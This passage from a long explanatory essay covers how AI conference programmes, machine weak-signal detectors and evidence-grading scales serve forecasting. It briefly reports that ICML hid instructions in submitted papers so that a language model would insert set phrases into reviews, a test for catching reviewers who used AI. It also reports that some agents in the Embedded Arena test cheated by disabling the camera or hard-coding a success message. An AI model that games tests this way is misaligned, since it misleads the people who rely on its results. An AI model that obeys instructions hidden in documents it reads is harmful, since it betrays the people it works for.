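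Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the reviewers' scores had predicted influence. Seven years later, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, weak but real. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising poor papers than good ones.

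Part of that contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. Citations also measure attention as much as quality. Even so, an oral slot is a poor predictor of a paper's influence, and a single acceptance is weak evidence of where the field is going.

Counts of hundreds of papers are more reliable, because most of the luck averages out. If a subject has 272 accepted papers, chance in the decisions would move that number by about 15 either way. Larger counts don't remove the effect of shared taste, however, because if most reviewers are tired of a subject, any committee will accept fewer papers on it.

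### A programme is old news

NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May 2026 for full papers and planned to notify authors on 24 September. The main sessions began in Sydney on 8 December, so the newest results in the submitted papers were already seven months old. One of these papers tests GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had since replaced with newer models.

Most of the work has been public for part of that time. For example, one of the four best papers that NeurIPS (2025) announced on 26 November 2025 was about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. Zihan Qiu and colleagues, many of them on the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, added a gate that can turn down each part's output, and found that models with the gate performed better and trained more stably. They released the preprint in May 2025. In September, at about the time NeurIPS was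 telling authors which papers it had accepted, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a model that uses gated attention. Anyone who waited for the prize learned of the method six months after the preprint and more than two months after the model was available to download.

The delay can be much longer. NeurIPS (2026) also lets researchers present papers they have published in certain journals. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of the 88 such papers in 2026, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Its preprint dates from October 2023, more than three years before the conference, and companies' practices have changed since.

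Closed laboratories leave a different kind of gap, because they withhold details of the work they announce. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test scores in a technical report but withheld the model's size, training data, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. The 2025 prize committee commended Qiu and colleagues for sharing their results when others working on large language models had become less open.

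A subject can fade from a programme because it failed, or because it worked so well that companies stopped publishing on it. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, an article for the cloud-computing company Nebius, measured subjects by the words in abstracts. They found that "chain-of-thought" and "test-time scaling", both terms for having a model reason at length before it answers, each lost about 40% of their share between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December. Leading companies had built such reasoning into their products, so the decline does not show that it had stopped mattering. It may have become too ordinary to mention in an abstract.

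### Measuring a subject's share

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, lists 1,899 acceptances for 2020. The chairs accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025, and Sokolov and Kogan count 7,896 in 2026. When the total grows this much, a subject's share of papers matters more than its count, as it does in AI news coverage.

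A subject with 38 papers in 2020 made up 2% of the programme. To keep that share, it needed 106 papers in 2025 and 158 in 2026. The programme grew by 49% between 2025 and 2026, so a subject whose papers increased by a third that year saw its share fall, even if its paper count was a record.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, are a good example. Sokolov and Kogan found 272 papers on them at NeurIPS 2026, 252 at ICML and 210 at ICLR. NeurIPS had the most papers but the smallest share, at 3.4%. The order of the other two depends on the denominator. ICML's share is 4.0%. ICLR's is 3.9% of its whole main programme but 4.3% if the count leaves out papers that introduce benchmarks, which NeurIPS puts in a separate track. (The second figure assumes that none of the 210 are benchmark papers.)

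Small counts need extra caution. Papers that mention GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips, rose from 6 at ICLR to 22 at NeurIPS. The number nearly quadrupled, but the share of all papers at each conference only slightly more than doubled. If the true share had been equal at both conferences, ICLR would have had about 11 of the 28 papers, and chance alone would produce six or fewer roughly one time in twenty. That is modest evidence if someone chose the subject in advance, and weaker evidence if they picked it from a long list because its count had changed. The comparison also mixes change over time with differences between the two conferences. Comparing NeurIPS with the previous year's NeurIPS avoids that problem.

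Published totals can mislead too. Paper Copilot shows 5,526 NeurIPS submissions for 2025 and an acceptance rate of 95%, because its total covers only papers with public records. The true rate was 24.5%, up from about 20% in 2020, so acceptances have grown faster than submissions. The 2025 chairs write that lack of space played a negligible role, so it does not explain why a subject has few papers, at least in the main track.

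A checkable claim would be "At least 5% of main-track papers at NeurIPS 2027 will have 'agent' or 'agents' in the title." Titles are public, so anyone can repeat the count. Whoever sets the threshold should first count the same words in the 2026 titles, because the 3.4% figure comes from a different method. Software can also sort papers by meaning instead of fixed words, but that has its own problems.

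### Workshops, prizes and sponsors

Workshops are one-day meetings on a single theme, which researchers propose and organise. They are the most forward-looking part of a programme. NeurIPS (2026) published its list of workshops on 10 August, more than six weeks before authors learned whether their main-track papers had been accepted. It suggested 29 August as the deadline for workshop papers, so they can include results almost four months newer than those in the main track.

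The organisers chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. Of the 48 in Sydney, 12 (25%) have "agent", "agents" or "agentic" in the title, while 3.4% of main-track papers are on agents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. Researchers probably see agents as the next big subject and have also noticed that the word helps a proposal. Reviewers judged proposals partly on novelty and potential impact, which encourages fashionable titles.

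Workshop counts are also a poor measure of interest, because the selectors balanced research areas and had a limited number of rooms. If proposals on agents doubled, the selectors might accept only a few more.

Individual workshops are more informative than the total number. The Sydney list includes a *First Workshop on Meta Agents*, about agents that manage other agents. Researchers who organise a first workshop on a subject expect enough others to attend. The list also has a *Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, about safety and security, so researchers have been organising workshops on that subject for some time. Whether the meta-agents workshop returns in 2027 is a good indicator to write down now.

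Prizes depend on a few people's judgement. The NeurIPS main-track chairs started with about 85 candidates, roughly 70 chosen for high reviewer scores and 15 nominated by area chairs (NeurIPS, 2026). They voted the list down to 14, heard the case for each from its area chair, and picked four best papers and two runners-up. One winner, *Nemotron-Cascade*, describes how to train a reasoning model on one kind of task after another. Another settles a question in learning theory that had been open since the 1990s, and a third helps ecologists decide which wildlife recordings to check by hand. A reader couldn't work out from these papers, excellent as they may be, what most AI researchers were doing in 2026.

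The ICLR committee gave one of its two main prizes to a theoretical paper for its strong conceptual message, "notwithstanding critiques" (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). That is a reasonable basis for a prize, but it rewards an interesting idea more than a settled result.

A theme that turns up in several places deserves more attention. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) lists two outstanding papers, both about diffusion models, which start from noise or blanks and refine the whole output step by step. One concerns diffusion models that write text, a possible alternative to the usual method of producing one word at a time. NeurIPS accepted at least two Sydney workshops on the same idea. Different people made these choices, so they are partly independent signals, though they all read the same preprints.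 This is fair evidence that researchers take the approach seriously, but hardly any evidence that such models will replace the current ones.

Sponsors are the least useful part of the programme for judging research. NeurIPS scheduled an expo day and three days of exhibits in Sydney. Companies come to recruit and sell, so a new kind of exhibitor may be a weak signal that a company expects customers, but it is not evidence that the product works. Nebius gave prizes of computing time to 20 papers on problems that it and its customers work on, so the prizes are a decent guide to what Nebius hopes to sell computing for.

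### Bigger words, invented references and AI-written papers

NeurIPS abstracts now use more words that stress things such as novelty, importance and scale. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted these words using lists from earlier research. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or about one extra word in a 200-word abstract. It rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning.

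The gap widened after 2022, and Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that AI writing assistants are the cause. The timing fits, but competition for places was also growing, and the rise began years before those assistants were common. A word list also can't be used to distinguish a boast from an accurate description, since some methods really are novel. Strong adjectives in a programme are now weaker evidence of a real advance than they used to be.

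Fabricated references are a more serious problem. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked each one by hand. About 1% of the scanned papers were affected, and reviewers had missed every case. Ansari classified 66 of the citations as entirely invented and most of the others as mixtures of real and false details. GPTZero benefits from such findings, but at least one of its examples is hard to dispute, because it lists an author called "Firstname Lastname".

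Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found the same problem at three major conferences on language technology. They identified 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from about 0.3% to 2.6% of all papers. They checked only certain kinds of reference, so the true numbers are probably higher. They warn that a false reference does not prove AI wrote the paper, because authors sometimes copy errors from search engines or reference managers. Ansari traced one of the invented NeurIPS references to an early version of someone else's preprint.

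A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that source, though the paper's experiments may still be sound. A searcher who finds a striking claim in a paper's survey of earlier work should therefore open the cited paper before logging the claim.

Organisers responded in 2026 with differing rules. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result, to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs saw AI-written papers as an acute risk to peer review. According to Sokolov and Kogan, the chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18%) after a check for AI text. NeurIPS also banned reviewers from using AI, except in one voluntary experiment, while ICLR allowed it if reviewers disclosed it.

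ICML assigned each reviewer either a strict or a permissive policy on using language models. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, by the area chair leimao, describes how the organisers caught violations. They hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model put particular phrases into its review. If a person confirmed the violation, the organisers rejected the reviewer's own paper. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability, began to require a statement on the use of generative AI.

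These changes affect what submission counts mean. FAccT's submissions rose by 21.3% in 2026, to a record 985. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that the main association for language technology was considering limits on submissions for the first time. Submission counts used to be a rough measure of research effort because each paper took months of work. They become a weaker measure as AI makes papers quicker to write. If a conference limits submissions, a fall in the count might reflect only the limit.

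### Press reports from conferences

Journalists cannot read 7,896 papers, so they rely on someone else's selection, often the prizewinners, the papers from a famous laboratory or a company's list of favourites. A conference report can therefore look like a survey of the field when its author has followed one committee's choices.

NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to summarise their accepted papers in plain language, in up to 150 words, partly for journalists. These summaries should reduce misunderstandings, but they also give reporters the authors' own account of why their work matters. Five articles based on the same summary count as one report.

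The best coverage reports failures as well as successes. Sokolov and Kogan describe *Embedded Arena*, a test in which AI agents fit image-recognition models onto tiny chips. The best agent beat a human expert on one chip, but some agents cheated by switching off the camera, feeding in dummy inputs or writing a fixed success message into the program. A report that mentioned only the win over the expert would be accurate but would mislead anyone forecasting how far people can trust such agents.

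An item from conference coverage belongs in the log under the date of the paper's first preprint. Otherwise a method posted in May can appear in the log again in December as if it were new.

### What leads, what lags and what is fashion

First-time workshops are the best leading signal in a programme. They show where researchers expect activity before there are many papers, though many of the themes will presumably not develop further. Conference rules and violations of them are an underrated signal, at least for claims about how people use AI. The rejected position papers and the invented references were by-products of what researchers were doing that year, and they became public within months. Detection errors make the exact numbers uncertain.

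Main-track papers lag by at least seven months, and prizes and journal papers by more. Preprints and released models give earlier news of a method. The programme is better for checking whether an earlier signal lasted. If a subject's share of the main track grows for three years running, many separate groups have found it worth months of work.

Workshop titles, adjectives in abstracts and the exhibit hall mainly show which topics are fashionable. They are useful evidence for a claim such as "More researchers will work on agents next year", because fashionable topics attract students and money. They should barely change a forecast about whether agents will become more reliable.

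## Finding weak signals by machine and what tests have shown

Nobody can read a year of news or a whole conference programme, but software can sort that much text by meaning. Because it doesn't need a list of search words, it might detect a new subject before the subject has a name. Few tests report numerical results, and two of the most useful date from September 2026.

### From text to clusters

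Most systems follow roughly the same steps. *BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) describes a typical one, developed at the French electricity grid operator RTE. A language model first turns each document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An article about "layoffs" gets a vector close to that of one about "job cuts". The software then compresses each vector to five numbers, because dense groups are hard to find among hundreds of dimensions, and looks for clusters of documents with similar vectors. Each cluster becomes a topic, labelled with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere.

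To follow topics over time, the software processes news in two-day slices and research papers in seven-day slices. It compares each new cluster of documents with existing topics and adds it to one if they are similar enough. Otherwise, the cluster starts a new topic. When Boutaleb and colleagues set the similarity cut-off low, a few giant topics absorbed everything, and when they set it high, the news broke into fragments.

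Each topic also has a popularity score, which rises with every new document and shrinks when a time slice has none. With the paper's example setting, a news topic loses about 4% of its score after one empty slice and nearly 90% after five. Topics in the bottom tenth of recent scores count as noise, and those above the median count as strong signals. A topic in between counts as a weak signal if its score is rising and as noise if it is falling.

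These cut-offs are relative, so the software will nearly always label something a weak signal, even in a week when nothing important begins. In four years of *New York Times* articles, it usually found 10 to 20 weak signals every two days.

The coronavirus appeared as a weak signal in January 2020 and became a strong one within days. When the team gave the software a hint to collect anything resembling "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses", it picked up a 6 January article about a mysterious pneumonia-like virus, 12 days before the unaided version detected the subject. It also picked up a November 2019 report that schools in Colorado had closed because of a virus, almost certainly unrelated to COVID-19.

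The coronavirus story is a good illustration but a poor test, because everyone knows how it turned out. Boutaleb and colleagues admit that weak signals and noise behave very similarly in their data, and that they had no agreed set of right answers to check their results against.

### Articles that fit no cluster

Clustering of this kind leaves some documents ungrouped. Analysts usually discard these outliers as noise, but doing so can discard weak signals too, because the first article on a new subject has no similar articles to be grouped with.

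Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025), in *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, tracked what later happened to outliers in 102 French articles about a research centre that the energy company TotalEnergies wanted to build at the École Polytechnique. They clustered the collection again each time they added a month of coverage. On average, 80% of the outliers eventually joined a topic. This result is limited because all the articles concerned one dispute, and joining an old topic counted as much as helping to form a new one.

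Zve, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, separated outlier articles that precede a new topic, which they call anticipatory, from those that join an existing topic or stay isolated. They ran eleven language models on French news about hydrogen energy, and the models agreed on only a small set of anticipatory articles.

A scanner needs to recognise such an article early, not months later. In *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (September 2026), Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia tried to do this on the day an article was published. They collected 1,616 French articles on hydrogen and 2,445 on climate change from the spring of 2025, and reclustered each collection daily. They then trained a classifier to pick out the anticipatory articles using only what was available on the first day: the article's position among the vectors, its wording, and how people had shared it on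 X.

The eleven models often classified the same article differently, so Zve and colleagues counted how many labelled it anticipatory. They treated a hydrogen article as anticipatory if at least four models gave it that label (six for a climate article), and any article as an ordinary outlier if none did. They excluded the articles in between. In the strictest test, they trained the classifier on earlier articles and tested its predictions for the following seven days.

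The classifier was scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are anticipatory) with recall (the share of anticipatory articles that are flagged) and is high only if both are. F1 was 0.76 for hydrogen and 0.80 for climate, compared with 0.29 and 0.14 for flagging every article. The tests included only 42 anticipatory articles for hydrogen and 26 for climate, so the true scores could plausibly be as low as 0.65 or as high as 0.9.

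The classifier clearly does better than chance, but its task was easier than real scanning. The evaluation left out disputed articles, which are the hardest cases. A working scanner cannot leave them out, because the votes that identify them depend on what happens later. When Zve and colleagues kept nearly all the outliers and used a less strict test, F1 was about 0.77, compared with about 0.61 for flagging everything.

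Almost all of the classifier's success came from the articles' position. Articles far from every existing topic were the most likely to be anticipatory, partly by definition, since an article close to an existing topic tends to join it. The classifier also favoured articles from days when the collection held few outliers. Those were probably the early days, which left the most time for similar articles to appear.

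One correct prediction concerned an article from 25 April 2025 about German plans to store hydrogen in salt caverns. Two weeks later, a cluster about underground storage formed around it. Companies have stored hydrogen this way since the 1970s, so the subject was new only to the collection. Zve and colleagues warn that the method is not ready for use in monitoring and that a flag does not prove that an article is important.

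### Naming the precursors of AI topics

*BackTrend*, also from September 2026, is a harder test, in which a system has to identify what the new development is. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models and explainable AI, from a report by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They then worked backwards to the smaller research directions that came before each topic.

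They gathered about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024 and had a language model extract up to two research directions from each abstract published by the end of 2023. Some directions were problems, such as detecting machine-written text, and others were methods. This gave 133,426 candidates. For each one, the team calculated its share of the topic's papers in every year and applied four filters:

- The share had to follow a rising curve in the years up to 2023, which ruled out flat and declining directions.
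- It had to be low before the rise began, which ruled out directions that were already popular.
- The growth had to last until 2023, which ruled out directions that spiked and then faded.
- In 2024 the share had to reach at least 1.2 times its earlier peak.

Retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer, passed all four. With the 2023 share set to 1, their share rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022 and 2.95 in 2024.

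Only 125 candidates got through. Two researchers on the team reviewed them and kept 66, rejecting almost all the others because their yearly counts were too patchy to show a real rise. The 66 belong to 18 of the 25 topics.

The 2024 figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because the counting method changed. Up to 2023, a paper counted towards a direction if its abstract matched. For 2024, it counted if it cited one of the direction's early papers. This lets the team follow a direction after its name changes, but researchers also cite early papers in passing, so part of a jump like the one to 2.95 may come from the new method.

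Zhou and colleagues then gave the topics to seven AI systems and asked each for at least ten precursors per list, using only what was known at the end of 2023. A language model from a different family judged whether each answer named the same specific direction as one of the 66 signals, and two people who checked the answers reached similar scores. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 10.1%, and its first ten guesses recovered 18.5% of the signals. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 5.7% and recovered 14.4%. Newer models may do better.

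Even with access to the literature, one research agent missed most of the signals. It recovered 6.6% of them without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4% with no limit on searching.

Many wrong answers were close. Under trustworthy AI, for example, the list includes helping people trust a system to the right degree. GPT-5.4's answer was to make a model's confidence more accurate, which is a related but different problem.

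The F1 score understates the systems' performance. Zhou and colleagues scored problems and methods separately, which produced 30 lists, 16 of them with a single signal. A system that gave ten guesses per list and found every signal with one guess each would average an F1 of only about 33%. Two annotators also examined 100 answers that matched nothing on the lists. One judged 57 of them to be plausible weak signals, and the other judged 49. The recovery rate of 18.5% is more informative because extra guesses do not lower it.

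In other ways the test was easier than real forecasting. The systems had information about which topics had matured, which no forecaster has in advance. DeepSeek-R1 and the other models that worked from memory had also been trained on text written after 2023, and the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore it. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the cut-off. Models with no training text from after 2023 might well score lower.

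The 0.80 for clustering and the 10.1% for language models measure different things, and nobody knows how the two approaches compare on the same task. Zve and colleagues' classifier answered yes or no about each article it received, and between 8% and 17% of those articles were anticipatory. The systems in BackTrend had to produce the right direction, at the right level of detail, from an almost unlimited range of possibilities. The subjects also differed, since Zve and colleagues used French news on hydrogen and climate, while BackTrend used AI research. Zhou and colleagues left clustering out because these methods produce groups and trends, and turning a group into a named precursor would take an extra step that has no standard procedure.

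### Looking for facts that do not fit

*C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) tries a third approach, closer to how an analyst reads the news. The software breaks text into short facts, each linking two things, such as a company and a contract. For each year, a language model summarises the main story and picks out facts in tension with it. If a later year's facts continue the same thread, the software raises an alert. The paper's example is OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. The change meant little on its own, but within a week OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the US defence research agency, and in June 2025 it won a defence contract reportedly worth $200 million.

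The team tested the software on 773 facts about OpenAI, nearly all from the company's Wikipedia page, and looked for early signs of five turning points. An alert counted as correct if it came within the right period and shared enough key words with the known early signs. F1 was 0.61 when at least one shared word was required, 0.43 with two and 0.27 with three, compared with 0.07 for BERTrend under the three-word rule.

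These results are promising, but the test was very small. The periods were long, almost eight years in one case, and the team added 16 facts by hand because Wikipedia had missed them. Lairgi and colleagues also replaced all the names with invented ones, in case the language model was reproducing OpenAI's history from its training data. They stress that performance barely changed. That is true under the looser rules, but under the three-word rule F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, a drop that could be due to chance with so few turning points.

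### The hindsight problem

Lairgi and colleagues chose turning points that had already happened, and Zhou and colleagues chose research directions that had already grown. A benchmark built from past successes can measure how many of them a system finds, but it provides little evidence of how often developments that looked just as promising failed.

One example in BackTrend's data is contrastive pretraining, a way to train image models without human labels. Within research on self-supervised convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, it grew from one paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023. In 2024 only 7 of 664 papers followed it up, because researchers had moved the method to a newer kind of model. The benchmark's rules would therefore count flagging it in 2023 as a mistake, even though there were excellent reasons to flag it at the time.

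The seven topics without signals offer a limited check on false alarms, since the correct answer for each is an empty list. Every system named precursors anyway, about six per list on average. Zhou and colleagues report this but leave these topics out of the F1 scores, because F1 is undefined when there is nothing to find.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Someone who writes test questions from later news will ask little about it, although forecasters before the closure could have asked plenty about its coming year. Search results can also reflect hindsight, even with a date limit. One search returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

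The same problem affects language models that forecast events from news. If a model has already read about an outcome, it may remember the outcome instead of predicting it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that the test then understates the model's real error.

### Counting false alarms

False alarms matter because true precursors are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are true precursors, and that a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It finds 80 of the 100 precursors but also flags 495 of the 9,900 other items, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

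Perfect recall would raise that only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 45%. Developers who want useful alerts should therefore focus first on reducing false alarms.

In BackTrend, the 66 signals are about 0.05% of the candidates. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the same detector's flags would be right. BackTrend's filters are strict, so the share of directions worth knowing about is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

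The best evidence on false alarms comes from an older and much larger test. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) grouped tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, based on which papers cite each other, and forecast which clusters would increase their share of all research by at least 8% a year over three years. Because it made a forecast for every cluster, it could count failures as well as successes.

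Their data show that a very simple rule would have caught most of the fast-growing clusters. In 2013, 27,302 clusters had at least 20 papers, and 1,177 of these (4.3%) went on to grow that fast. The rule flags every cluster whose share is at its highest level so far, using one number that anyone with the data can look up. It would have caught 82% of the fast growers and flagged 17% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of nearly 5, and 18% of its flags would have been right.

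Klavans and colleagues' full method also uses the age of a cluster's papers, changes in the age of the work they cite, and the number of papers in leading journals. Its accuracy target came from weather forecasting, where three-day forecasts of major storms are correct about one time in three and miss about half of the storms. The method met that target in six of nine broad fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* later applied it to 55,975 clusters and forecast this kind of growth for 3–4% of them.

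But when Klavans and colleagues included clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the year of the forecast, the method missed the target in every year they tested. A subject with 20 papers a year is still small, but a good specialist has probably heard of it. So forecasts based on growth work worst for the weakest signals.

### What machine scanning is good for now

Machine scanning is good for deciding what to read. At 50 items an hour, reading all 10,000 items in the example would take 200 hours, while reading the 575 flagged ones would take less than 12. A searcher who reads only the flagged items misses 20 of the 100 precursors, which is acceptable for anyone who could never have read all 10,000. Because six out of seven flags are wrong, a flag, like a headline, is a reason to open the article but not to change a forecast.

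The coronavirus example suggests that the software works better when a person tells it roughly what to watch for. Someone with a list of indicators can turn each into a short description and have the software collect articles that resemble it, including those that use unexpected words. This makes the software a useful addition to counting articles by hand. The outliers are also worth checking now and then, because a word search and a chart of popular topics are both likely to miss them.

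Language models are useful for suggesting possible precursors if someone checks each suggestion against dated papers. They are poor at returning an empty result, so a request for ten weak signals will usually produce several even if none exist.

None of these tests measured how well a scanner works on current AI news, and results on French hydrogen coverage may not carry over. A searcher can find out by adding every item the software flags to the log and checking after a year how many led to anything. The log should also include a sample of the items the software did not flag, since otherwise nobody can tell what it missed.

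## Scales for grading evidence and how well people use them

A log of headlines, papers and software flags does not show which entries deserve the most weight. Intelligence officers, medical researchers and engineers have already faced this problem, and each profession built its own scale. The scales measure different things, which is easiest to see by applying them all to one announcement.

On 27 February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its new AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents and cut the time customers needed to finish their business from 11 minutes to under two. News outlets in many countries repeated the figures.

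### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer grades each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
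| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's past record, and the number reflects how likely this particular report is to be true, given everything else the officer knows. In the older NATO wording, which Valentina Dragos reproduces, A means "a tried and trusted source" and F means a source nobody has used before. Officers should choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

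That distinction is useful for AI news, since a newspaper with an excellent record can accurately report a company's exaggeration. But the code handles the Klarna story badly. Few readers have tracked whether Klarna's statements about its software turn out to be true, so most would have to choose F for the letter. The number is more misleading, because dozens of outlets carried the figures and seemed to confirm them, although all of them relied on Klarna. The code also gives one rating to a whole report. That works for a single claim such as "the enemy will attack this camp tomorrow", but Klarna made several claims, and some were much easier to believe than others.

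### How officers and analysts use the code

The earliest evidence comes from the US Army. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of the ratings officers gave to reports during a field exercise. Officers rated fewer than half of the reports. Of the ratings they gave, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6), and 74% were B2.

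Perhaps most of those reports deserved a B2, but it is also a comfortable choice because it lets the rater recommend the information without fully vouching for it. Either way, if three reports in four have the same code, the code does little to help readers sort them. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' credibility ratings about half the time. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions did not help.

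Samet gave a series of written tasks to 37 Army captains who had almost finished an intelligence course, and repeated most of them two weeks later. In one task he gave the captains one of the two ratings in a code and asked how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten captains treated the ratings as independent, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most probably be rated 3. Samet thought this reasonable, because when nothing else is known about a report, its source's record is the best guide to whether it is true.

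In another task, the captains estimated the probability that a reported event would happen, for each of the 25 codes from A1 to E5. On average, each step down the number scale lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, and each step down the letter scale lowered it by only about 7. They gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being right and an A5 report 38%.

The captains largely agreed on which codes were better than others, but not on what the codes meant. "Possibly true" meant a probability of 40% to one captain and 80% to another, and "fairly reliable" had the same range. Even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70% to 100%. These results probably make the code look better than it is, because Samet had already excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent.

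*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports another of Samet's results. The captains had chosen which of two reports, such as an A3 and a C1, was more likely to be true, and had separately given a probability for each code. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the choice or were equal. This figure is not in Samet's Army report, so it probably comes from an article he published the same year. Counting ties exaggerates the inconsistency, but the great majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

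Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes, with no report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be and how likely they would be to use it. Participants gave every rating except trustworthiness twice, so that the team could measure how consistent each person was.

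Both groups gave higher ratings when either half of the code was better. Neither half clearly had more influence on the accuracy ratings, unlike in Samet's study, where the captains had at least been told what the reports were about. For trustworthiness, both groups gave more weight to the source. The analysts rated A5 information as less likely to be accurate than E1 information but more trustworthy, though the two questions differed by only one word. In both groups, only the accuracy rating consistently predicted whether people would use the information.

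Nobody yet knows whether codes whose two halves match, such as A1 or E5, are easier to use, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues found that people repeated their ratings most closely with matching codes. Kelly and colleagues found that people were most consistent with moderate mismatches such as A3. Analysts were least consistent with perfect matches, while in the public sample consistency on perfect matches did not differ reliably from consistency on other codes. Kelly and colleagues think the earlier result came from a formula that made extreme ratings look consistent. But their own formula mildly penalises extreme ratings, and A1 and E5 attract the most extreme ones, so it may have pushed the result the other way. When they used the earlier data to compare only codes that usually get middling ratings, people rated the matching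 code C3 more consistently than E1, but not reliably more consistently than A5.

Professional analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that working as an analyst does little to improve how someone reads these codes. But only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, and an analyst who uses them every day on real reports might do better.

### GRADE

Medical researchers grade a whole body of studies instead of a single report. Their most widely used system is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low.

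Reviewers then lower the level for any of five reasons: the studies have design flaws, they contain too little data to exclude other answers, they disagree with each other, they cover different patients or treatments from the ones in question, or unfavourable results have probably stayed unpublished. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), reviewers should suspect unpublished results when the evidence consists of small studies that industry paid for. Much of the evidence for AI products fits that description. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* also lists three reasons to raise the level: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining distortions that would make the effect look smaller than it is.

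Before any of this, reviewers decide exactly which claim they are grading, because the grade depends on the claim as well as the evidence, as it did with the Reuters story about Q*. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia. The combined trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 52. That whole range supports the claim that steroids prevent some deaths, so reviewers leave the level unchanged. Part of the range contradicts the claim that steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, so reviewers lower the level for that claim. With no other problems, the same trials provide high certainty for the first claim and moderate certainty for the second.

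GRADE also offers some evidence about how detailed a scale can be before people struggle to use it. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simplified version of the method after 20 years of papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised. Guyatt and colleagues dropped the separate thresholds for moderate and large effects from this version because users had found them difficult. They also note that users struggle to decide whether a problem should lower a rating by one level or two. One reader replied in a letter that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies look credible. That can happen with any scale, because a formal label looks like the result of a careful assessment even when it isn't.

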